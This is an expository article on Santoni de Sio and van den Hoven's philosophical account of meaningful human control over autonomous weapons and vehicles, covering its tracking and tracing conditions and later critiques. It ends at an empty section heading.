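# Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's philosophical account of meaningful human control

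## The problem the paper set out to solve

Meaningful human control is control over an autonomous system that keeps humans morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. From 2013 on, diplomats, campaigners and military analysts used it widely without agreeing on what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, offered what they took to be the first full philosophical account of the concept. They proposed two necessary conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans (tracking), and at least one human must be able to understand the system and their own responsibility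 for it (tracing).

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that van den Hoven first conceived the approach. Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing, while van den Hoven wrote the section on tracking and part of the section on tracing. The journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* received the manuscript in October 2017 and published it on 28 February 2018. The two started from weapons but meant the theory to cover other machines too, including self-driving cars.

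### A phrase from the weapons debate

Governments and campaigners spoke of "human control" over weapons before 2013. Article 36, a British NGO that works to limit the harm weapons cause, added the word "meaningful", as Kerstin Vignard recorded in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

The problem arose from confusion in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be a small technical step, and "entirely legal" so long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. The organisation Article 36 objected to both statements in *Killer Robots* (2013).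 It pointed out that some human will always set some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough. A promise of human control therefore rules out very little by itself.

Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and listed minimum requirements. The operator and the people who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object came up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The word "individual" matters as much as "meaningful". One attack may cover several objects, but in Article 36's view control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves through a series of attacks that each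 require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. In a later memo, Article 36 (2014) argued that commanders must make their legal judgements about individual attacks because the rules of humanitarian law apply at that level.

The phrase "meaningful human control" reached diplomats quickly. The Arms Control Association reported that Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons in April 2013, and that campaigners then pressed for talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The first CCW meeting of experts on these weapons ran in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 87 participating countries in *Nations confront killer robots challenge*. Many states welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, according to Vignard, while others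 wanted more work on the concept. A US official told the Arms Control Association that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading".

Many people accepted the phrase before anyone had defined it, partly because the two ideas underneath it are hard to reject. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) wrote that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, without any clear awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. The vagueness was also partly deliberate. Roff and Moyes, who ran Article 36, wrote that the details had been left open to encourage discussion and agreement, and that "meaningful" mainly indicated that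 the definition still had to be worked out. Vignard added that governments can talk about control without technical expertise and without predicting where the technology is going. Vignard even doubted that the phrase needed a precise definition, since treaties on the conduct of war already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

But supporters of meaningful human control meant different things by it. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, while others wanted control over the weapon, or over critical functions such as selecting targets. Some thought a person had to make every decision to attack, while others thought good design and predictable behaviour were enough. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, found that some treated the phrase as a guide to complying with the existing laws of war, and others as an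 additional rule that could make a weapon illegal even if it met all the existing ones. Horowitz and Scharre warned that the phrase risked becoming "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" if it was left undefined.

Attempts to define meaningful human control also met with problems. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that since at least the catapult, soldiers have used weapons without such awareness and without being able to stop a projectile after launch. They instead proposed requiring informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and well-tested weapons with trained operators. Roff and Moyes listed predictable, reliable and transparent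 technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

These lists overlap a good deal, and each relies on a word such as "adequate" or "sufficient" that still has to be defined. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remarked that Roff and Moyes's elements amount to neither a definition nor a philosophical theory. Without a theory, they argued, policy-makers and designers cannot tell which regulations and design guidelines follow from the principle. An engineer writing a specification has a harder time working with a vague term than diplomats, who can do so for years. Diplomats had still not settled the matter when Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. By then, states had endorsed retaining human responsibility for lethal decisions, but Amoroso and Tamburrini found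 no consensus beyond that.

### Three objections to autonomous weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven traced the demand for meaningful human control to three ethical objections. In one, critics such as Noel Sharkey argue that robots of the near future will be unable to follow the laws of armed conflict, which require telling combatants from civilians, keeping force in proportion, and using violence only where militarily necessary. Giving them military tasks may therefore lead to more wrongs and crimes. Article 36's 2014 memo illustrates the difficulty with some existing munitions, which search an area for, say, the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches, which could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus.

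Other critics say it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. The Holy See has taken this position at the UN, and some writers class autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, wrong in themselves.

Another problem is the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Andreas Matthias's 2004 article on learning machines and Robert Sparrow's 2007 article on killer robots for the idea. Horowitz and Scharre describe how such a gap could open. People design, test, build and launch a weapon that operates lawfully when it functions properly, but it malfunctions and strikes the wrong target, which no human chose. They give the real example of the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003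 Iraq war and killed the pilots.

A legislature might try to close the responsibility gap by making someone, such as the commander, legally answerable for whatever the weapon does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this works only for some kinds of liability. Tort and strict liability require a fairly simple causal link between the person and the event. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and if the commander had none of these, a conviction would be unfair and hard to obtain. So political will is not enough to make someone answerable unless that person had the right sort of control. Better sensors might one day meet the complaint about ability, but not the complaint of principle. Whether a responsibility gap opens depends instead on how people and machines work together, and the 2018 account has most to offer on that question.

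### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

The familiar remedy of keeping a person "in the loop", somewhere between the sensors and the trigger, does not ensure that the person knows what the weapon is firing at or why. In the standard counterexample, which Horowitz and Scharre describe and credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro, someone in a room has the job of pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon.

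Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the case of the operator with the button to separate presence from control. A person can have full causal power over one part of a process and none over the parts that matter more morally. The operator decides when to fire but has no say in the choice of target, and lacks the information and options needed to refuse for good reasons. They add that even a substantial, intentional contribution may fall short of meaningful control if the person cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or misjudges what the system can do. An officer who deliberately launches a weapon but badly overrates its ability to recognise civilians is in that position.

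Horowitz and Scharre compare the extreme case of the light bulb with that of a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything this pilot knows about the target also comes from sensors and computers. But the pilot combines it with knowledge of the missile and the wider situation to judge whether firing is lawful and appropriate, and Horowitz and Scharre count this as clear human control. Dependence on machines therefore does not destroy control by itself. The loss of control has to do with how the person relates to the whole process, but the example does not explain that relation.

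By 2018, there were several proposals for keeping meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. Roorda thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures could preserve control. Others stressed training for commanders, or programmers' awareness of their own moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that some of these might be necessary, or even sufficient, but saw no good way to judge without an account of what control is.

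### An answer that engineers can use

They also wanted an account that engineers and policy-makers could apply. A programmer cannot test a system against the bare demand that control be "meaningful". They relied on value-sensitive design, an approach to the ethics of technology on which van den Hoven had already published. Its followers hold that ethical aims should shape a technology during the design phase, while they can still make a difference, and that ethicists should eventually state those aims as requirements for systems, engineering and software.

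People in the weapons debate had noticed this lack. Roff and Moyes cited van den Hoven's work on value-sensitive design in their 2016 briefing, but noted that military and commercial secrecy could limit the public dialogue the approach needs. They also conceded that there was no agreement yet on the form of control designers should build in.

This practical aim narrows the choice of theory, because designers could do nothing to secure control if it depended on some metaphysical power of the human will.

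### Compatibilism and guidance control

Philosophers of moral responsibility ask when people control their actions well enough to be morally responsible for them. Incompatibilists think this requires a special power to decide and act outside the causal influence of genes, brain, upbringing and circumstances. Some of them, called libertarians (in a non-political sense), believe that humans have this power. The rest, called free will sceptics, believe that nobody has it and so nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for what they do without this power, even if their actions have causes like everything else.

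Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from compatibilism because the alternatives do not suit their purpose. Sceptics deny that there is any responsibility to preserve. Libertarians ground responsibility in something exclusively human, which they think invites the conclusion that delegating any decision to a machine makes responsibility vanish. They add in a footnote that this thought often supports the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. Their reading of libertarianism is a little hasty, since a libertarian could answer that the commander freely chose to launch the weapon and is responsible for that reason. Compatibilism also does not answer the objection that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, which Asaro, for one, bases on human dignity. It does allow delegation and responsibility to coexist, so one can ask under what conditions they do.

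Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume required only that an action come from the person's own desires and intentions, without outside coercion. This condition is too weak, because people with serious mental disorders may also act on their desires, and the operator with the button would meet it too. Present-day compatibilists require a capacity for rational control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use one influential version, guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. They call it a promising starting point but take no side on whether it is the best theory of responsibility.

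Guidance control concerns the process, or "mechanism", that leads a person to act, and it has two parts. The first is that the mechanism must be moderately reason-responsive: it must be able to recognise strong reasons to act or to refrain, and produce the fitting action, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Suppose an agoraphobic sees someone in the street who needs help and could give it without serious risk. The agoraphobic accepts that there is good reason to go out but stays in. Because recognising the reason does not lead to action, the mechanism is not responsive enough to ground responsibility. Considering other circumstances is only a way to test the mechanism actually at work, and does not imply that the person could have brought those circumstances about.

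The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Someone who has undergone brainwashing or covert psychological manipulation may weigh considerations and adjust to them flexibly, and so pass the test of reason-responsiveness, but the reasons are somebody else's. Fischer and Ravizza say that agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, an agent must see that their decisions have effects in the world, see that others may react morally to the agent because of those effects, and hold both views on the basis of appropriate evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The person cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it knowing that it responds to no reasons.

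Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside a single person. Computer ethicists had long debated responsibility for what machines do without drawing on this literature. To connect the two, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which a human acts. In support, they cite philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that the mind can extend into the tools a person uses. They give this step only about a paragraph, though the rest of the theory depends on it. If this step holds, one can ask whether a commander, a control room and a weapon together respond to the right reasons, and whether that whole arrangement is anyone's own, just as Fischer and Ravizza did for a single mind.

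## Tracking: the system must respond to human moral reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the reason-responsiveness half of guidance control into the tracking condition, which they apply to the whole system of people, sensors and software. To be under meaningful human control, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This requirement holds however many devices, models or layers of software separate a human from the final effects. A system that fails it is not under meaningful human control, even if it works efficiently and serves a worthy goal. Because the response must be verifiable, a good record is not enough, and somebody must be able to show that the system would respond properly in other cases too.

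### Nozick's theory of knowledge

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief and still lack knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a viewer who sees Federer beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leaves to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is justified, but it is true by luck.

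Nozick's theory rules out this kind of luck. A person S knows a proposition P when:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails condition 3, because the old recording would have produced the same belief if Federer had lost.

Conditions 3 and 4 concern what would happen if things were different. An ordinary "if … then" in logic is true whenever its first half is false, so a detector that had never come near a child would automatically satisfy "if children are present, it reports them". Nozick's conditionals are harder to satisfy, because the detector must be disposed to give the right answer in situations it has never encountered.

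Suppose an officer relies on some method to find out whether children are present at a target. Conditions 3 and 4 then become:

- If there were no children at the target and the officer used the method, it would not report children.
- If there were children at the target and the officer used the method, it would report them.

A detector that reports children at every target, even empty ones, never misses a child, but the officer learns nothing from it. Never reporting children would avoid false alarms but miss every child. No real sensor is right every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say people may have to set a reliability threshold for each purpose, but they do not suggest one.

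### Following the facts and the reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require "dual tracking", meaning that the system must follow the morally relevant facts and its behaviour must also follow the moral reasons of the humans behind it. Detecting the facts is not enough, because a weapon could detect children perfectly and still fire at them. In their example, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the commander might in principle have reason to attack. The commander's reasons change with the facts, so the weapon's behaviour must change too. The reasons can also change while the scene stays the same. If a ceasefire begins, the weapon must hold its fire.

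Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system without dual tracking to a person acting from a phobia or under the influence of a strong drug.

### An accurate classifier that tracks snow

A system can give the right answers while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies and "unfailingly" sorts new pictures, but by detecting snow in the background. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the classifier labels a photograph "wolf" whenever it detects snow and "husky" otherwise, and someone tests it on two sets of 1,000 photographs.

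| Invented numbers | Ordinary set | Winter set |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 490 | 490 |
| Wolves on grass | 10 | 10 |
| Huskies on snow | 10 | 450 |
| Huskies on grass | 490 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 980 (98%) | 540 (54%) |

The classifier is the same in both tests. It labels 490 huskies correctly in the ordinary set, but it would have labelled any of them "wolf" if the dog had been standing on snow. A rival classifier that used the animal's features and was right 95 per cent of the time on any background would score lower on the ordinary test, with 95 per cent against 98. It would still be the better tracker, because its answers depend on the animal.

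The real classifier was less accurate than the 2018 paper suggests. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned that it might be using the snow or background. After the students saw which parts of each image had led to the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

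More than a third of these trained students trusted a classifier that tracked snow, even though the ten examples included a husky on snow labelled as a wolf. The sample was small, but the result is relevant to the requirement that tracking be verifiable.

### The Falklands missile

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give a military example, which does not hold up. They write, without citing a source, that in the Falklands war the British Navy's Goalkeeper, an automatic gun system that defends ships against missiles, classified an incoming Exocet as friendly. The missile was made in France, but Argentina had fired it. In their account, the system tracked the type of missile when it should have tracked whose missile it was.

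The story seems to go back to HMS Sheffield, which an Exocet hit on 4 May 1982. The following February, a defence minister told Parliament that the ship's computers had worked effectively and that allegations of a mistaken "friendly" identification were "without foundation" (Hansard, 1983). A minister's denial is weak evidence by itself, especially as the government kept the most damaging findings about the ship's loss secret for decades. But the navy's board of inquiry pointed to other causes. The crew failed to act on a warning from HMS Glasgow, and the Sheffield had no close-in defence system such as Goalkeeper. A transmission from the ship's own satellite equipment had also blocked the receiver meant to detect enemy radar.

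The Sheffield failed to respond to the facts because of its officers and procedures as well as its equipment. This still fits the 2018 account, which counts the human operators as part of the system.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control even if it sometimes goes against its operator, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or others. A self-driving car, for example, should obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar reading of them. The standard also varies with the setting, so a robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of a user's distress than a robot in a shop should.

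Engineers can improve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings, without making the machine more intelligent. For example, if a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane can keep it from encountering them.

Whether a system meets the tracking condition therefore depends on which reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that someone must decide which norms and values a system should follow before anyone can say whether it tracks them. People who accept the condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

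### The commander who breaks the law

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict but uses it in an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and to the features of the environment that matter to the plan. They accept that meaningful human control therefore does not make a system morally good. The commander is plainly culpable, so there is no responsibility gap.

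But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that critics of autonomous weapons "seem to be right" that current robotic systems fail dual tracking. These systems probably cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires, or adjust to all the morally relevant features of a battlefield. The unlawful commander's weapon has the same defects, yet it satisfies the tracking condition. If the commander's own aims can be the relevant reasons, whether a weapon satisfies the condition depends on who uses it and for what, so the same crude weapon would fail under a commander who wanted to spare civilians but pass under one who did not care.

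Their own counterfactual test makes the verdict on the commander harder to defend. If this commander had wanted to obey the law, the weapon would still have been unable to do so. Its behaviour matches the commander's wishes only by coincidence, just as the snow classifier is right about huskies on grass. They could reply that the system includes the commander, and that a law-abiding commander who knew the weapon's limits would not have launched it. This reply is fair, but it would also help many current weapons meet the tracking condition, as long as a well-informed and law-abiding person decides when to use them.

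The example weakens Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's general claim. If the relevant reasons are those of humanitarian law, current weapons fail tracking, but so does the unlawful commander's weapon. If the relevant reasons are whatever the person in charge wants, the commander's weapon may pass, but we can no longer say that current weapons fail as a class.

### From steering right to doing well at work

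Designers need to know which reasons a system should respond to. To help them, *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Suppose a car steers right. The driver may be leaving the motorway so as to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the same turn. The intention to steer right is proximal, since it is simple and close in time to the movement. The plan to get home is more distal, and the driver's career goals are more distal still. Social norms and laws are even further along the scale, which therefore includes the reasons of governments as well as those of drivers.

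Only the order of the reasons matters. If a person on Earth steered a vehicle on Mars with a delay of about 14 minutes, the intention to turn would still be the most proximal reason.

Traffic psychologists had already distinguished a driver's general plans from manoeuvres and from operations such as braking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio extend this distinction to other people's reasons, and they think it shows what went wrong in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry and killed its driver. The car responded to the driver's immediate ("proximal") intentions, and would have stopped if the driver had braked. But it failed to respond to the driver's more general intention to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry, and did not slow down and pull over when the driver ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can sometimes increase human control,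 because it lets a car respond to more of what people want.

They also sketch a rule for resolving conflicts between reasons. The car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving herself through fog. The car lets her until it has to swerve around a wreck she has not seen. John, whose car is on autopilot, reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car takes away his control, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

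This rule favours safety and law over the driver's freedom, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules could favour the driver. They leave open the normative question of which reasons a system should track. The scale does not settle this question, because a more distal reason is not necessarily more important. For example, a driver's ambition to do well at work is more distal than a sudden wish to let a stranger cross the road, but that does not mean the car should put the ambition first.

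### Good reasons and actual motives

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this work on tracking focuses on the wrong kind of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts, and Veluwenkamp treats it as a mental state made up of a belief and a desire. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason.

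Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the 2018 account draws its appeal from theories of individual responsibility, which concern normative reasons. A drug addict acts on a strong desire for the drug and a belief that taking it will satisfy that desire. These are motivating reasons, but the addict cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. If responding to one's own motives were enough for control, the addict would be in control.

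The proximity scale still applies despite this objection, since both kinds of reason can be proximal or distal. But designers would have to consider what drivers have good reason to do, as well as what they intend. Philosophers who hold that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations would dispute part of the argument. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions, so tracking actual intentions would still be a mistake.

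If Veluwenkamp is right, the unlawful commander's weapon fails the tracking condition, because the commander's wish for an advantage does not justify the attack. The commander is still to blame, which suggests that tracking does not determine who is responsible.

### Can tracking assign responsibility?

Veluwenkamp's other objection is about exactly this. It has three premises:

- **P1.** An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
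- **P2.** The tracking condition plays an important part in assigning that responsibility.
- **P3.** If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.
- **Conclusion.** The account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

In support of P1, Veluwenkamp points out that people asked for meaningful human control because they worried about responsibility gaps. They want somebody to be responsible, and they want to be able to find out who. A weapon that always minimised casualties might be following an admirable rule, but if it killed someone unjustly, no one could tell from the rule whom to hold responsible.

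The evidence for P2 comes from supporters of the account. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, say that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps determine who controls it and to what extent. This would connect a person to an outcome even without a direct causal link.

P3 depends on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for everyone, and agent-relative reasons, which refer back to the person who has them. If someone should visit a woman because she is their mother, the reason is agent-relative. If they should visit her because it would make her happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and visiting a stranger who would become just as happy would be equally good. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, any moral reason that a car's operator has is also a reason for its designer, so finding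 that the car followed those reasons does not single out either of them.

The argument is valid, but P2 is open to doubt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely mainly on the tracing condition to link a system to a responsible person, and the statements Veluwenkamp quotes to support P2 come from later papers. The conclusion also matters only to people who think all reasons are agent-neutral, or who want an account that leaves open whether they are. An account meant for engineers and governments probably should not require them to reject utilitarianism.

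Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many moral theories. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then the theories of responsibility they started from would no longer support their account. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely on tracing alone, the option Veluwenkamp finds most plausible.

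### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even if everyone agreed on which reasons matter, those reasons might not favour one action over another. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, and for many people it would not. Kozlovski thinks such choices are common and that the literature on meaningful human control has largely ignored them.

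Kozlovski also doubts that systems should track only normative reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, intending to gamble away their child's college fund. There are strong reasons against the trip, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Yet it seems right for a car to refuse when its user wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. Designers need some way to tell these cases apart. Veluwenkamp could answer that people's right to choose where they go is itself a strong normative reason. The car would then still be tracking normative reasons, but its designers would have to decide how much that right weighs against the child's interests.

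One existing proposal is to set explicit moral limits on what a system considers. For example, a car would stay off lawns except in an emergency and would not evaluate its passengers' destinations. Kozlovski thinks this would help with the gambler, but the reasons within those limits may still not settle a choice.

Kozlovski thinks the proximity scale does not solve the problem either. To settle every conflict, it would need to give each reason a numerical value, but reasons often have no common unit of measurement. For example, an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions can negotiate or punish them, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A computer could assign numbers to all of these and calculate an answer, but Kozlovski finds the idea absurd, because several responses may be reasonable and no calculation can show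 that one is best.

This is not quite fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that proximity is a relative position and do not present it as a measure of importance. But on their reading, the scale still does not help with the mutiny. Justice and deterrence are both distal reasons, and the officer could not choose between them by knowing how far each is from the action.

Kozlovski mentions two ways people might choose in such cases, without claiming that either would work in a machine. They could define what they are comparing more precisely, although the choice of definition may be arbitrary. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests, they could commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to take it. Chang's suggestion seems to require a person who can make the commitment.

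A weaker tracking condition can avoid this objection. A system could still respond to reasons by ruling out actions they clearly forbid, such as executing soldiers for asking to be paid. If several acceptable options remained, a designer would have to choose among them in advance or leave the decision to the officer.

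## Tracing: a human must understand the system and answer for it

A driver who crashes while too drunk to react has no real control at the moment of the crash. We still hold the driver responsible, because they chose to drink knowing that they would be driving and what could happen. Philosophers call this tracing, the idea that a person may be responsible for something they could not control at the time if they were responsible for getting into that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the philosopher Manuel Vargas's observation that nearly everyone in the debate about free will relies on the idea. Tracing can also clear the driver if someone else tampered with the brakes or slipped a drug into the driver's tea, because the responsibility then goes back to that person.

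The tracing condition applies this idea to autonomous systems and replaces Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a mechanism be the agent's own. The drunk driver's case involves one person and an ordinary car, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need tracing to work when many people contribute to an outcome and when intelligent machines make some of the decisions.

### The pilot and the collision avoidance system

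Their example is a modern aircraft whose collision avoidance system makes the plane swerve to safety and coordinates with other planes nearby. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default. They can override it, and airlines have policies on when they should, for instance when the other plane's pilot has obviously overridden their own system.

A pilot may discover only in an emergency, when it is too late, that the system will not let them do what they ought to do. Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that people who work with such systems have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them meet their obligations, or to have someone else check. A pilot who could have checked and did not is in much the same position as the drunk driver.

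But no pilot can check everything. Pilots rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff whom they may never meet. If the pilot did what could reasonably be expected and the designers did not properly understand their own system, responsibility may trace back to the designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers also have a duty to build systems whose users can find out, without undue difficulty, what the system will and will not let them do.

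### What the condition requires

The full condition requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

1. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
2. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

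The "moral reactions" are mainly blame and demands for an explanation. A system may respond to reasons very well even if no human understands it and answers for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a victim of brainwashing.

The abstract of the 2018 paper gives a weaker version of the condition, requiring only that people can always trace the outcome of a system's operations back to at least one human. A log of who launched each weapon would satisfy this version, even if it named a conscript who did not know what the weapon did. The full condition would exclude this case, because the conscript lacks the required understanding.

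Tracing also has to hold before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to ensure that some people are "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, whereas we trace the drunk driver's responsibility only after the crash. The two requirements do not quite ensure this. A junior tester might know a weapon's faults and expect to be blamed for them, yet have no power to stop its release. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, partly fix this by requiring that the person actually have sufficient knowledge and moral awareness, as well as the capacity to do what their role demands.

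### When nobody has the whole picture

Suppose the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training with the weapon and overrate it. Nobody intends misuse, and all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere in the organisation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless conclude that the weapon may be outside meaningful human control, and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

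To prevent a bad attack, the same person has to see it coming and regard it as theirs to prevent. The programmers could see it coming but think preventing it is someone else's job, while the commanders would stop it if they saw it coming. Afterwards, the commanders can say they did not know, and the programmers can say the decision was not theirs. A person who meets both requirements has neither excuse. That person need not be an expert in everything. The commanders meet the condition if the programmers explain clearly where the weapon fails and the commanders understand the explanation.

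But this verdict is hard to reconcile with the exact wording of the condition. The second requirement is met if a person is in a position to understand that others may blame them. The programmers surely are, since they could easily work out that people will ask who built the weapon. Read literally, then, the condition is satisfied and there is no gap. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the example, they apply a stricter test: the person must be "aware" that others will attribute the machine's behaviour to them. But under that test, programmers could avoid responsibility by never thinking about it, which most people would call negligence.

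### Must a human decide on each attack?

The tracing condition bears directly on whether every attack needs a human decision close in time to it. Asaro and O'Connell think it does, while Roorda thinks NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Roorda argues that there is no responsibility gap, because commanders who follow the procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, responsibility traces back to their culpable decision to do so.

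Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from far away and well in advance. They also agree that legal and social rules help settle who is responsible for what. But they doubt that existing rules will be enough for every future weapon, because a rule that requires commanders to understand a weapon does not ensure they do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on how much a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon. The general would need to compare its accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, and judge whether it could comply with humanitarian law in the place where it would be used. The general would also need to consider how closely people must supervise the weapon, how well trained they are, whether they could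 switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over. Few commanders could do all this well without special training.

The second requirement is also in doubt. Several researchers have argued that people who depend on computers for their decisions can come to feel less responsible for the results. Making a commander legally responsible does not necessarily make the commander feel responsible.

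Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but are closer to the critics for now. They think highly autonomous weapons could one day be under meaningful human control, given better technology, better institutions and limits on where armies use them. But a weapon of the kind available in 2018 would not be under such control if it started attacks without supervision on an unpredictable battlefield. Asaro and O'Connell's solution must also meet the tracing condition, which an operator who approves every attack but badly overrates the weapon does not satisfy.

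### How much understanding is enough?

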